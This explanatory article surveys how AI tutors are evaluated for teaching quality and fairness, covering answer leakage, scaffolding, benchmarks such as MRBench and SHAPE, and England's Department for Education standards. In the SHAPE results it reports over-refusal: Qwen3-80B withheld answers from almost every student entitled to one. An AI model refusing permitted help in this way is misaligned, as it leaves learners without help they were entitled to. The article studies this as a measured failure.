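# How to assess AI tutors for helpfulness and fairness

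## Why is a correct answer not enough from an AI tutor?

An AI tutor is a language model, or a product built on one, that teaches students through conversation or written feedback on their work. A language model is a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. Tutoring software is much older than language models. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of the field up to August 2026, that earlier systems worked well, but people had to write all the feedback rules and subject knowledge by hand. Today a developer can create a fluent tutor with a single prompt.

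It is harder to tell whether an AI tutor teaches well than whether its answers are correct. A tutor can get every answer right and still teach badly, because solving a problem and teaching someone to solve it are different tasks. Adak and colleagues point out that a model trained to be correct will usually write out the whole answer, whereas a good tutor often holds it back and asks a question or points to a mistake.

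### General assistants and teaching products

Millions of students take their school questions to a general assistant. ChatGPT, the best known, had 1.2 billion users by October 2026, not only students, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. By default, it tends to just give answers, and Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own team agrees. *LearnLM* (2024), by Google's LearnLM Team, attributes this tendency to developers tuning these systems to present information rather than to engage a learner as a human tutor would.

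The simplest remedy is to tell the assistant to tutor. A developer places standing instructions ahead of the conversation, and these make the same model behave differently. ChatGPT's study mode worked this way at its launch in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes instructions written with teachers and other experts to encourage active participation, keep the mental load manageable and give feedback that a student can use. OpenAI also acknowledged that this approach led to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) noted that anyone could turn the mode off partway through a conversation, so students could still get the answers.

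Around spring 2026, according to the commentary *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, OpenAI removed study mode from ChatGPT's ordinary menu, though people using the web version could still open it by typing a slash. ChatGPT was now supposed to detect when a student was studying. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version for teenagers. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the company applies this version automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 and to those it estimates to be under 18. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT For Teens With Stronger AI Safeguards* (2026) lists Study Mode among the teen version's features.

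Guided Learning, a mode of Google's assistant Gemini, goes beyond instructions. According to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, it also uses LearnLM, a family of models that the company fine-tuned, or trained further, for learning. The LearnLM Team trained the models without committing to one theory of good teaching. Its training examples include a description of the teaching wanted, so that a teacher or developer can later supply their own.

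Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy, was a teaching product from the start. Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* contrasts it with the big companies' tutoring modes because it came with tools for teachers and a connection to Khan Academy's lessons. Its makers could also set how it behaved. *One Click Away*, a working paper on a two-year trial in Tennessee middle schools, describes a Khanmigo "configured to coach rather than give answers".

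An AI tutor is a model together with its instructions and settings. The same model may teach quite differently under other instructions or with its study mode off, so a test result applies to the whole combination, not to the model alone.

### Four accurate replies to one wrong sum

Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. The right answer is 5/6. A quick check shows that 2/5 is wrong, because it is less than 1/2, the amount the student started with. A tutor could send any of the following replies, all of them accurate.

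| Reply | What the tutor writes | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | Halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, so turn both into sixths: 1/2 = 3/6 and 1/3 = 2/6. Together they make 5/6. | Read the steps and follow them |
| Hint aimed at the error | You started with 1/2 and added something to it. Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? | Compare the fractions, notice the contradiction, work out what caused it and find another method |
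| Praise with a vague prompt | You've set your work out clearly. Have another look at your answer. | Find out whether anything is wrong, then what it is, then how to put it right |
| Drill on easier sums | Try these first: 1/5 + 2/5, 2/7 + 3/7, 1/4 + 1/4. | Add fractions whose bottom numbers already match |

A checker who looked only for false statements would pass every reply. An adult who just needed the number, say to add up quantities in a recipe, would also pass them all but would find three of them annoying. The full solution is easily the best reply by the standard of general helpfulness, which is how useful a reply seems when people judge it as the work of an ordinary assistant.

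Whether a correct answer helps a student depends on what the student already knows. A student who has never seen two fractions rewritten with the same denominator may learn a lot from one worked example, particularly if a new problem follows immediately. But if a student learned the method last week and made a careless mistake, giving the answer takes away the chance to catch it. Researchers call this second case answer leakage, where the tutor gives away the answer or a key step before the student has had a fair chance to find it.

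The hint only works for a student who can tell which of 2/5 and 1/2 is larger, and any other student now has a second problem to solve. The praise is friendly and implies that something is wrong, but a student who believes in adding tops and bottoms will check that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 3 = 5 and find nothing to change. In the drill, a student who applies the same faulty rule to 1/4 + 1/4 will get 2/8, which is 1/4 again, and an alert tutor could use that result to show the student the mistake. But a student who already knows how to add quarters to quarters will get every sum right and learn nothing that helps with 1/2 + 1/3.

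*When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues) sorts tutors' moves by whether they make the work more accessible or more demanding. Explaining a method, supplying an answer, hinting and simplifying the task all count as support. Asking students to justify an answer, or to find and fix their own mistake, raises the demand. Praise does neither. The full solution and the drill both count as support, even though the student only reads the solution but has to calculate in the drill. These categories help describe what a tutor did, but deciding whether it was the right thing to do takes some knowledge of the student.

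Suppose two students send this same wrong sum in the same words, and only the names on their accounts differ. One receives the hint and the other receives the drill. Both replies are accurate, and neither student could tell from their own reply that anything was wrong. But if this keeps happening, one student spends the term reasoning about why halves and thirds do not simply add, while the other practises sums that may already have been easy. A single pair of replies proves little, because a language model can answer the same message differently on different occasions. If one name consistently received the hint more often over many pairs, that would mean the name was affecting how the tutor taught.

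A demographic cue is any information that suggests a student's group, such as a name, a stated identity or a way of writing. Instructional fairness requires that the quality of teaching not depend on the student's group, though people disagree about what exactly this demands. Checking a tutor's arithmetic is not enough to determine whether it meets this requirement.

### The assistance dilemma

The choice between the four replies reflects an old problem in instructional design, which Koedinger and Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a short statement from a research centre on learning, describes the benefits and drawbacks of giving more or less help. With little help, students have to build the knowledge themselves, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. With a lot of help, they receive information they would never have come up with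 alone, but they may pay less attention and may not remember what they read.

LearnLab connects this to the long debate in education between direct instruction and discovery learning, without taking a side. It proposes specifying the ways help can vary, then looking for the best level given the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows. In the fractions case, the tutor could vary how much of the method it reveals, or how long it waits before revealing any of it. There may well be a best setting for a particular student on a particular day, but rules such as "never give the answer" and "always explain fully" will each miss it for some students.

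Help that tries to strike this balance is usually called scaffolding. It is temporary support that makes a task manageable while the student still does the thinking. For 1/2 + 1/3, a tutor might draw two bars of equal length, cut one into halves and the other into thirds, and ask what size of piece would fit both. The student still has to work out that the answer is sixths. On later sums, the tutor leaves the bars out.

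A tutor can also over-scaffold, which means giving support that removes more of the student's thinking than the situation calls for. Whether a move is over-scaffolding therefore depends on the student. In one of the transcripts that Zhang and colleagues collected, a student starting a new problem said they could manage without help, but the human tutor still walked them through every step with guiding questions. An experienced teacher who reviewed the session called this over-scaffolding and added that the tutor had lost the chance to see what the student understood. Tutors need that information to decide how much help to give.

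### What an evaluation can score

A turn is one message by the tutor or the student, and a dialogue is the whole sequence of turns. A marker who reads only one turn can misjudge the tutor. Suppose the tutor sends the hint, and the student replies that 2/5 is smaller than 1/2. If the tutor then writes out the whole sum in sixths, it has given the method away, and a marker who saw only the opening hint would miss this. A full solution looks like poor teaching on its own, but the tutor may follow it with 1/2 + 1/5 and ask the student to explain each step.

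Teachers can read and mark dialogues, but that is slow and costs money, so researchers often use language models. A model that scores a tutor's turns or dialogues against written criteria is called an AI judge, and one that plays the student in a test is called a simulated student.

Zhang and colleagues use both a simulated student and an AI judge. They take the transcript of a real session with a human tutor, stop it at a moment that experienced maths teachers have identified as important, and let an AI tutor continue from there. In some runs they give the AI tutor only a general request to use what it knows about great tutoring, while in others they specify when to support a student and when to demand more. The simulated student bases its answers on a description of how the real student behaved and on the full original transcript. The exchange stops after three tutor turns and two student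 turns. The AI judge then describes what the tutor did, breaks that description into short single statements, and uses them to decide whether the tutor scaffolded, whether it pushed for harder thinking and whether it over-scaffolded.

This set-up lets any number of tutors face exactly the same moment with the same student. But the student is simulated and may catch on more smoothly than a real one would, so Zhang and colleagues treat theirs as a placeholder.

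An evaluator, human or machine, has to decide whether to assess tutor behaviour, student response or learning gain. Tutor behaviour is what the tutor says, such as whether a hint addressed the actual error or gave the answer away. An evaluator can score this before the student replies. Student response is what the student does next, such as noticing that 2/5 is too small, guessing again or closing the window. Learning gain is the student's improvement on later work done without the tutor. To measure it here, an evaluator would test the student on adding fractions before the tutoring, then set a problem such as 1/4 + 2/3 a week afterwards, without the tutor. The evaluator would also need a comparison group, because students also learn in class.

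Adak and colleagues divide the evidence more finely, into five levels. The lowest is evidence about a single reply or component, and the second is evidence about the quality of the teaching. Both concern the tutor's behaviour. The third is evidence about what follows in the task or the conversation. The fourth is measured learning gains in real learners, and the fifth is either transfer to new material or retention after a delay. The levels rank how strong a claim about learning a study can support, not how good the study is. A careful study of teaching quality can be better research than a weak study of learning gains.

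Nothing guarantees that the three move together. The student who received the full solution can type 5/6 at once, which counts as a success if the evaluator is scoring the student's response. A week later, the same student may write 1/4 + 2/3 = 3/7, using the old method. The student who received the hint might need six more messages to reach 5/6 and look weaker until the later test. A simulated student can't be used to distinguish these two cases because it takes no later test, and Adak and colleagues insist on real learners for claims about learning. Even one later test may not be enough, and OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) raises the question of how to track a learner's progress over time as well as on a final exam.

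What an evaluator scores also affects which kinds of unfairness they can find. Comparing replies to messages that differ only in the student's name would catch a tutor that sends hints to one name and drills to another. It would miss a tutor that gives everyone the same hint in words some students don't know, so that one group learns less from it. Finding this gap would require testing real students from both groups after they stop using the tutor.

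## What counts as help to a learner?

Anyone who scores a tutor's behaviour needs a written definition of good behaviour. Several research groups and the British government have produced one since 2024. All of them want the tutor to withhold the answer at least some of the time, but they disagree about when the student may have it and how human a tutor should sound.

### Eight questions about one reply

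*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) compares four earlier sets of criteria, no two of which covered the same things. It combines them into eight dimensions, which form the basis of MRBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a way of scoring them).

Each of MRBench's 192 cases is part of a school maths conversation that stops just after the student makes a mistake or gets confused. Seven language models, told to act as expert tutors, each wrote the next reply. Four trained markers then labelled the replies on every dimension. The markers all had postgraduate degrees in computer science, but they did not need teaching experience.

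| Dimension | What the marker asks | Desired label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Has the tutor recognised a mistake in the student's work? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does the reply point accurately to a real mistake and where it is? | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does the reply give the final answer, right or wrong? | No |
| Providing guidance | Does the reply offer correct and relevant help, such as a hint, an explanation or an example? | Yes |
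| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
| Coherence | Is the reply consistent with what the student said before? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is the reply encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does the reply sound natural, not robotic? | Yes |

A tutor's score on a dimension is the percentage of its replies that received the desired label. Most dimensions also have a middle label, "to some extent", which does not count toward the score. A neutral tone does not count either, so most of the models scored badly on tone even though the markers found no offensive replies.

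A tutor can do well on some of these dimensions while giving hardly any help. For 60 of the conversations, MRBench includes a reply by a novice human tutor. These replies tended to be short and vague, like the praise in the fractions example. The novices withheld the answer in 80% of their replies and sounded encouraging in 90%. But they gave proper guidance in only 12% and made the next step clear in fewer than 2%.

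GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced with newer models, had the opposite problem. It revealed the answer about 47% of the time, yet 76% of its replies earned the desired label for guidance, compared with 67% for expert human tutors. Both can be true because a correct explanation counts as guidance even if it ends with the answer. Maurya and colleagues told the markers to treat the dimensions as independent and left it to later research to determine which matter most. MRBench therefore gives each tutor a separate score for each dimension, and anyone who wants to rank the tutors must decide how much good guidance makes up for revealing the answer.

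The list also has a gap, because only the final answer counts as revealing. No dimension penalises a tutor for giving away everything that leads up to it. Suppose the student has written 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and the tutor replies: "Good try, but you can't add the bottom numbers, because halves and thirds are different sizes. Turn them into sixths, 3/6 and 2/6. What do they make together?" This reply could plausibly earn all eight desired labels, even though the student only has to add 3 and 2.

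### How other benchmarks choose their criteria

The BEA 2025 shared task, held for a workshop on language technology in education, was a competition to build the best automatic marker of tutors' replies. It reused MRBench's scheme. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes how over 50 teams built systems to predict the labels that human markers had given to the replies.

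The organisers kept four of the eight dimensions: mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and actionability. They dropped human-likeness because current models' replies overwhelmingly sounded human. They also dropped the separate label for revealing the answer, although they still say in their description of guidance that a good tutor should not reveal it immediately. The markers followed MRBench's scheme, in which guidance gets a "yes" if it is correct and relevant to the mistake. So a tutor that explains well but reveals the answer is penalised less under these four criteria than under the original eight.

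Kochmar and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways. Exact scoring kept the three labels separate, while lenient scoring merged "yes" with "to some extent". Under lenient scoring, a vague remark that something is wrong counts as much as a clear identification of the mistake. Guidance was harder to predict than mistake identification. On a measure that weights the three labels equally, the best systems scored about 58 out of 100 for guidance and 72 for mistake identification.

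*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether the tutor can do the maths. Two of its seven tasks concern the subject itself: solving a word problem and breaking a solution into guiding questions. Three concern the student's work: judging whether a solution is correct, finding the first wrong step, and reaching the right answer after the student has proposed a wrong one. In the last two, the model writes the tutor's next message, once after a short instruction and once after a longer one that lists good teaching behaviours.

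To score these messages, Macina and colleagues trained a small model on examples of more and less effective teaching. It learned to score questions and hints higher than messages that give the answer away. A tutor's overall score is its win rate, which is how often its message scores higher than the one a human teacher wrote.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, solved 88% of the problems but had a win rate of only 6% with the short instruction. Llama 3.2-3B, a small general model, solved 60% and had a win rate of 64%. Macina and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching. The trade-off is not strict, since a version of Google's LearnLM solved 94% and also had a win rate of 64%. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% with the short instruction to 82% with the longer list of teaching behaviours. These models date from 2024 or early 2025.

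A high win rate shows that a tutor's messages look like scaffolding, but not that the student needed scaffolding at that point. Since the scoring model learned to favour hints, a tutor that gives a lost student a full worked example will probably score badly for it.

Two benchmarks are called TutorBench. For the one that the data company Scale AI published in 2025, experts wrote separate criteria for each of 1,490 cases, with more weight on the most important ones. Some cases call for an explanation suited to a confused student, some for feedback on the student's work and some for a hint. A full explanation may therefore earn credit in one case and lose it in another.

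The other TutorBench, from *DeepTutor* (2026), focuses on what the learner knows. It uses university textbooks and research papers, and includes invented learners whose profiles list each topic as known well, partially known or unknown. An evaluator can then check whether the tutor addressed a gap in that learner's knowledge.

### A formal rule for when to give the answer

*SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an exact rule. It starts with a graph of the subject, in which each point is a concept and each arrow runs from a prerequisite to a concept that requires it. The arrows never form a loop, so no concept can be its own prerequisite. The graph of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, has 211 concepts.

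Each student has a mastery set, s, which contains the concepts the student has mastered. The set does not represent partial mastery. For a question q, the required concepts, Req(q), are those needed to solve it and all their direct and indirect prerequisites in the graph.

The tutor may give a direct answer if and only if every required concept is in the mastery set:

Req(q) ⊆ s

If the student is missing even one required concept, the tutor has to withhold the solution and teach. It starts with the teaching frontier, which is the set of missing concepts whose immediate prerequisites the student has already mastered.

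Take the question "What are the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2)?" Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the vector's direction, but some vectors stay on the same line and only stretch, shrink or flip. The eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix scales these vectors. The standard method for finding them uses the determinant, which is ad − bc for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d).

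To find the eigenvalues, we subtract an unknown number λ from the two diagonal entries and find the values of λ that make the determinant zero. Here this gives (2 − λ)² − 1 = 0, so 2 − λ is 1 or −1, and the eigenvalues are 1 and 3.

A real graph would split this method into more concepts, but three are enough to show how the rule works. Suppose matrix multiplication and determinants are both prerequisites of eigenvalues, and neither is a prerequisite of the other.

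| What the student has mastered | What is missing | Direct answer allowed? | Teaching frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Determinants, eigenvalues | No | Determinants |
| Matrix multiplication and determinants | Eigenvalues | No | Eigenvalues |
| All three | Nothing | Yes | Empty |

For the student who knows only matrix multiplication, the tutor could explain the formula ad − bc and ask for the determinant of the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). Zhao and colleagues would count this reply as pedagogical because it stays within the required concepts and teaches one on the frontier. They would not count a question about matrix multiplication, which the student has already mastered, or one only about eigenvalues, which the student isn't ready for yet.

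The student who has mastered all three should get the answer, 1 and 3. They may be checking their work or need the eigenvalues for a longer problem, and Zhao and colleagues accept both as good reasons to ask. The researchers argue that making students answer questions about things they already know wastes time they could spend learning something new.

The student in the middle row knows everything that comes before eigenvalues but not eigenvalues themselves. Eigenvalues are one of the required concepts, so the tutor still has to withhold the answer.

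### What withholding can cost

Zhao and colleagues built 9,087 test cases, each pairing a question with an invented student. They created the students by removing concepts from the graph, along with everything that depends on those concepts, so no student knows an advanced topic without its prerequisites. They then tested a range of models, most of them general-purpose models told to tutor, and calculated three percentages.

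Safety is how often the model withheld the solution when the student had not mastered every required concept. It has nothing to do with dangerous content. Helpfulness is how often the model gave a solution when the rule permitted one. Pedagogy is the share of the properly withheld replies that asked about a missing concept. These are some of the scores when students asked their questions in the ordinary way:

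| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Pedagogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 99.29% | 1.12% | 70.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 17.88% | 83.37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.86% | 38.55% | 84.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.05% | 98.32% | 80.58% |
| GPT-5 | 91.21% | 100% | 96.35% |
| SocraticLM-8B | 4.76% | 98.11% | 85.71% |

Qwen3-80B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an excellent safety score, but it also refused almost every student who was entitled to an answer. Its score therefore reflects a tendency to withhold answers rather than an assessment of what the student knew. SocraticLM, a model trained specifically for tutoring, gave nearly every student the solution.

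GPT-5 gave the answer in about 9% of the cases where it should have withheld it, but it never refused a student who was ready for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both counts, so a tutor can withhold answers reliably without becoming useless to students who already know the material. Scores for withholding fell when students pressed for the answer.

Zhao and colleagues define "helpful" more narrowly than usual. They measure helpfulness only for students who are allowed to have the answer, and they count a response as helpful if the model tried to give it. They record separately whether the solution was correct. Even an excellent hint to a struggling student adds nothing to the helpfulness score, although it may count towards pedagogy.

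The researchers also tried taking the decision away from the tutor by adding a step that works out the required concepts, compares them with the mastery set and then directs the model to answer or to teach. With this step, every model gave all the permitted answers under ordinary conditions. This suggests that models such as Qwen3-80B could have answered these students but were bad at deciding when to do so.

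### What the British government expects

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England, is mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. The department added standards on cognitive development on 19 January 2026. These cover much of what the benchmarks cover, but they apply to products rather than single replies.

The department expects an AI tutor not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. The tutor should begin with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually. Before explaining anything, it should ask the learner for input, such as a first step or what they understand so far. It should show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, and the only example it gives is reviewing prior knowledge.

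Products should also track and report when learners offload their thinking to the system. The signs include clicking a button that reveals the solution, pasting text into an answer box or choosing an option like "complete this for me". Teachers should receive figures for how often students ask for this kind of help and how much of it they get. If a product has a mode that gives full solutions more readily, the department wants some obstacle, or a teacher's approval, before a student can switch to it. ChatGPT's study mode would not have met this standard at launch, because students could turn it off partway through a conversation.

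The Department for Education's view of how a tutor should talk is harder to reconcile with MRBench. Maurya and colleagues reward human-likeness because they think students need to feel a connection with the tutor. The department expects products to avoid cultivating personal relationships, to avoid phrases such as "I think", and to describe themselves in terms of what they do. It also rules out flattery. A tutor that writes "I love how your mind works!" might get two desired labels on MRBench, for tone and human-likeness, and breach the department's standards twice. A reply such as "You've drawn the thirds correctly. What size of piece would fit both bars?" would satisfy both.

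The department also limits questions, counting persistent questioning as a way of artificially prolonging use unless it has a clear teaching purpose. A tutor that answers every message with another question could therefore breach this limit, even though MathTutorBench's scoring model might give each question a high score.

These standards may soon carry more force. The government has invited companies to build AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils and requires them to comply with the standards (*Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). Schools should have access to the tools from 2027. In November 2026 the department also began consulting on a safety certification scheme for education technology. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that companies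 may be legally required to take part if too few join.

### Can a fixed list fit the moment?

An experienced teacher might object that all of this misses the main skill in tutoring, which is choosing the right move for the moment, because a list that always ranks hints highest doesn't allow for that choice.

The eigenvalue question gives a way to test this objection. Suppose the tutor is considering whether to reply "1 and 3". Applied as written, the three sets of criteria lead to different decisions:

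| The student | MRBench | SHAPE | UK standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every concept and asks without trying | Doesn't apply, as there is no mistake or confusion | Answer | Withhold, unless this counts as reviewing prior knowledge |
| Knows every concept but slips in the arithmetic | Withhold | Answer | May answer, after hints |
| Doesn't know determinants, is confused and hasn't tried | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
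| Doesn't know determinants but has made a genuine attempt | Withhold | Withhold | May answer, after hints |

These sources agree on whether a tutor should reveal the answer only when a confused student hasn't tried. Zhao and colleagues base the decision on what the student knows, while the Department for Education bases it mostly on what the student has done. MRBench uses neither, because its desired label for revealing the answer is always "no". Maurya and colleagues justify this on the grounds that most of their conversations are short and the mistakes come early. That is a sensible reason for those 192 cases, but it doesn't cover a student who, ten messages later, has tried everything and is about to give up.

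So the objection holds for lists with one desired label for every case, but it is weaker against criteria that depend on the case. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a maths benchmark, has six fixed dimensions, but it scores each reply against criteria written for that problem and limited to the immediate next step. It still penalises a full solution every time. *TACT* (2026), which covers English lessons for speakers of other languages, has a separate criterion for the tutor's choice of teaching move. The tutor sees the conversation, the learner's level and the level of the task. An AI judge then compares the tutor's reply with the original teacher's and with a label for the kind of move that teacher made. Other criteria cover whether the reply suits the learner's level and whether it leaks the answer.

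This is still a fixed list, but one of its items is whether the tutor's move fitted the moment. That is hard to score because somebody has to specify the right move in advance, and two good teachers may choose differently. A tutor that agrees with one teacher can lose marks if the benchmark contains only the other's choice. Zhang and colleagues face a related problem when they rely on teachers to pick out the important moments in a session.

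SHAPE calculates the next concept from the graph instead of relying on one teacher's choice, so the result depends on which order the graph prescribes. A teacher could ask the student who knows matrix multiplication but not determinants to multiply the matrix by the vector (1, 1). The result is (3, 3), three times the original vector, so the student has found the eigenvalue 3. Multiplying by (1, −1) leaves the vector unchanged, which gives the eigenvalue 1. The student now has a good idea of what an eigenvalue is without having calculated a determinant. This lesson would break the rule under the three-concept graph because it teaches eigenvalues before determinants. The graph contains one sensible route through the subject, but there may be others.

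Zhao and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their students have either mastered a concept or not, which leaves out partial understanding and misconceptions such as adding the bottom numbers of fractions. What a student knows also stays fixed throughout the test, whereas a real tutor has to infer it from the conversation and update that estimate as the student learns. A graph of prerequisites suits linear algebra better than philosophy, where ideas often don't depend on each other in a strict order.

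The British standards leave most of these judgements to whoever applies them. For instance, a supplier has to decide what counts as a "genuine" attempt, and whether a student who wants to check an answer is reviewing prior knowledge. The department is working with the University of Oxford on a collection of practical examples, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined scenarios and interactions that show what the standards mean in practice.

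Evaluators can also test whether a tutor responds to a student's current situation, even if they haven't decided which response is best. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 real situations from an older kind of tutoring software that keeps an explicit record of what each student knows. They gave three language models the full description of each situation, and then versions with parts removed, such as the student's errors. If a tutor's advice stays the same when the error is removed from the description, the tutor isn't using the error.

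Borchers and Shou also scored how sound the teaching was. GPT-4o followed instructions reliably but tended to give direct feedback where an open question would have been better. They concluded that tutors based on such models were unlikely to match the learning benefits of the older software, though they tested models from 2024 and did not measure learning. Their method detects a tutor that ignores the student, but a tutor can respond to every detail and still choose a poor teaching move, so the soundness of each move needs its own score.

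## Does a tutor that seems helpful teach well?

Companies train their general assistants to be helpful, but a helpful reply is not always good teaching. Tutors therefore need a separate test, because a score for general helpfulness does not reliably identify the good ones.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that a tutor which seems helpful will teach well, because training that rewards helpfulness may conflict with giving the right amount of help at the right moment. To test this, an evaluator could run the same language model as a tutor and as an ordinary assistant. An AI judge would then score every turn twice, once for helpfulness and once on a teaching rubric, a list of criteria for good teaching.

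A statistic called Cliff's delta measures how well a score tells two groups apart. To calculate it, pair every score from one group with every score from the other. Count the pairs the first group wins, subtract the pairs it loses, and divide by the number of pairs:

δ = (pairs won − pairs lost) / all pairs

Suppose three tutoring turns score 3, 4 and 5, and three ordinary turns score 2, 4 and 4. The tutoring turns score higher in five of the nine possible pairs, lower in two and the same in two, so delta is (5 − 2)/9, or about 0.33. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher. A delta of 1 means every tutoring turn scores higher than every ordinary turn, and −1 means the reverse.

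Suppose that, over many turns, delta were 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for the teaching rubric. With no ties, a delta of 0.1 would mean that one kind of turn scored higher in 55% of pairs and lower in 45%, so a developer who used helpfulness to tell the two kinds apart would almost be guessing. A delta of 1 would mean that the rubric separated them completely.

Such a result would mean that the helpfulness score was little use for finding replies that teach well, not that helpful-seeming replies teach badly. A Cliff's delta of 1 would also call for some caution. The measure only uses the order of the scores, so it would be 1 even if every tutoring turn had scored only slightly higher than the turns it was compared with. A delta of 1 would also be less surprising if the tutor's instructions and the rubric were based on the same idea of good teaching.

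### What students get from an ordinary assistant

Many students use an assistant that hasn't been told to teach. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the responses an ordinary assistant gave to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university in 2024 and 2025. The students used a ChatGPT-like page running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. The model's only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

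Researchers at KAIST, a Korean university, sorted 14,637 replies into five levels by how much of the task each left to the student.

| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or have a go first | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant idea or to where the error is | 0.3% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | 40.3% |
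| Solving | Gives a complete solution that the student can use as it is | 55.2% |

More than 95% of the replies gave an explanation or a solution. About one in 340 gave a hint, although most of the criteria for tutors favour hints.

A language model sorted the replies, and two of the researchers checked it by labelling 300 themselves. They agreed with each other 95% of the time, but the model matched their final labels only about three quarters of the time. Most of its errors were between the top two levels. It marked 57 solutions as explanations and only nine explanations as solutions, so the real share of solutions is probably above 55%. The combined figure for the top two levels is more reliable, but the 2% for prompting is uncertain because the model found three cases in the sample and the researchers found none.

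Lee and colleagues also left out the last reply in each of the 2,214 conversations, because they wanted to see what the student did next. If students tend to leave once they have a finished solution, this omission would make solutions look rarer than they were.

The scale measures how much help a reply gave, not how much the student needed, so the 95% is not a rate of over-scaffolding. A student who asks what a confusing error message means may well need an explanation, and the assistant had no instruction to teach. Lee and colleagues present their figures as a baseline and don't say what level of help would be best.

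### Did the extra help show up in exams?

After a full solution, 29.7% of students' next messages asked the assistant to write something else, such as more code, compared with 19.2% after an explanation. Most of this gap disappears after accounting for the student's original request, because students who want code written get more solutions and also keep asking for code. Among students who had just asked for something to be written, 48.0% made another such request after a solution and 47.2% after an explanation. The overall gap is therefore weak evidence that solutions make students dependent.

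Students took the course's three exams without the assistant. Lee and colleagues first predicted each exam score from the student's earlier marks and how many messages of each type the student had sent. They then added the average level of help the student had received and checked whether the prediction improved.

| Exam | Variation explained without level of help | Variation explained with it |
|---|---|---|
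| First | 12.3% | 14.3% |
| Second | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Third | 24.0% | 25.0% |

None of these improvements was statistically significant. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

We can't tell from these data whether the level of help matters. Nearly all the replies were at two neighbouring levels, so students' averages couldn't differ much, which makes an effect hard to detect. Each comparison also included only 147 to 173 students, and the mislabelled replies would obscure any real effect. Controlling for message types might hide part of an effect too. If full solutions harm students partly by leading them to ask for more code, controlling for the number of those requests removes that part of the harm from the estimate.

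An average also can't show when the help came. Of two students with the same average, one could have received solutions after an hour of work and the other before trying anything. It would take classroom trials to find out whether AI help changes what students learn.

### Judging help by the moment

Zhang and colleagues built the TutorMoments test with the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit. The test takes the student's situation into account. It uses online maths sessions with American children in grades 2 to 7, mostly from schools in poorer areas. The human tutors were trained volunteers and college students. A typical session lasted 54 minutes and had 384 turns.

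Twenty-seven people who had taught maths for at least three years read 122 of the transcripts. They looked for moments where the tutor chose, or should have chosen, between supporting the student and pushing for harder thinking. For each moment, they wrote in their own words why it called for support or a push, what the tutor did and how well it worked. They also picked a cut point, always just after the student had spoken, where an AI tutor could take over without being committed to the human tutor's next move.

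One teacher marked each moment, and several others then described it independently, with an average of 3.5 descriptions per moment. By majority, the teachers judged that 738 moments called for support and 260 called for a push. A student with a misconception usually needs support, while one who keeps getting questions right is usually ready for a push. Zhang and colleagues tested the AI tutors on all 260 push moments and a random 260 of the support moments.

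Experienced teachers often disagreed. When more than one teacher gave a view, they were unanimous 68% of the time about whether support was appropriate and 63% of the time about whether a push was appropriate. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because teachers may have been thinking of different points in the same stretch of conversation. But some is real disagreement about teaching, so a tutor can lose marks for a choice that one of the teachers would have made.

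Each replay is only three tutor messages long. The researchers considered scoring the simulated student's progress too, but dropped the idea because these students weren't convincing enough. All three scores therefore describe the tutor's behaviour:

- Appropriate scaffolding is the share of support moments in which the tutor scaffolded without over-scaffolding.
- Appropriate rigor is the share of push moments in which the tutor pushed for harder thinking without over-scaffolding.
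- Avoiding over-scaffolding is the share of all 520 moments in which the tutor did not over-scaffold.

A tutor doesn't lose marks for both scaffolding and pushing in the same replay, since a sensible tutor might push, see that the student is lost, and then offer a hint.

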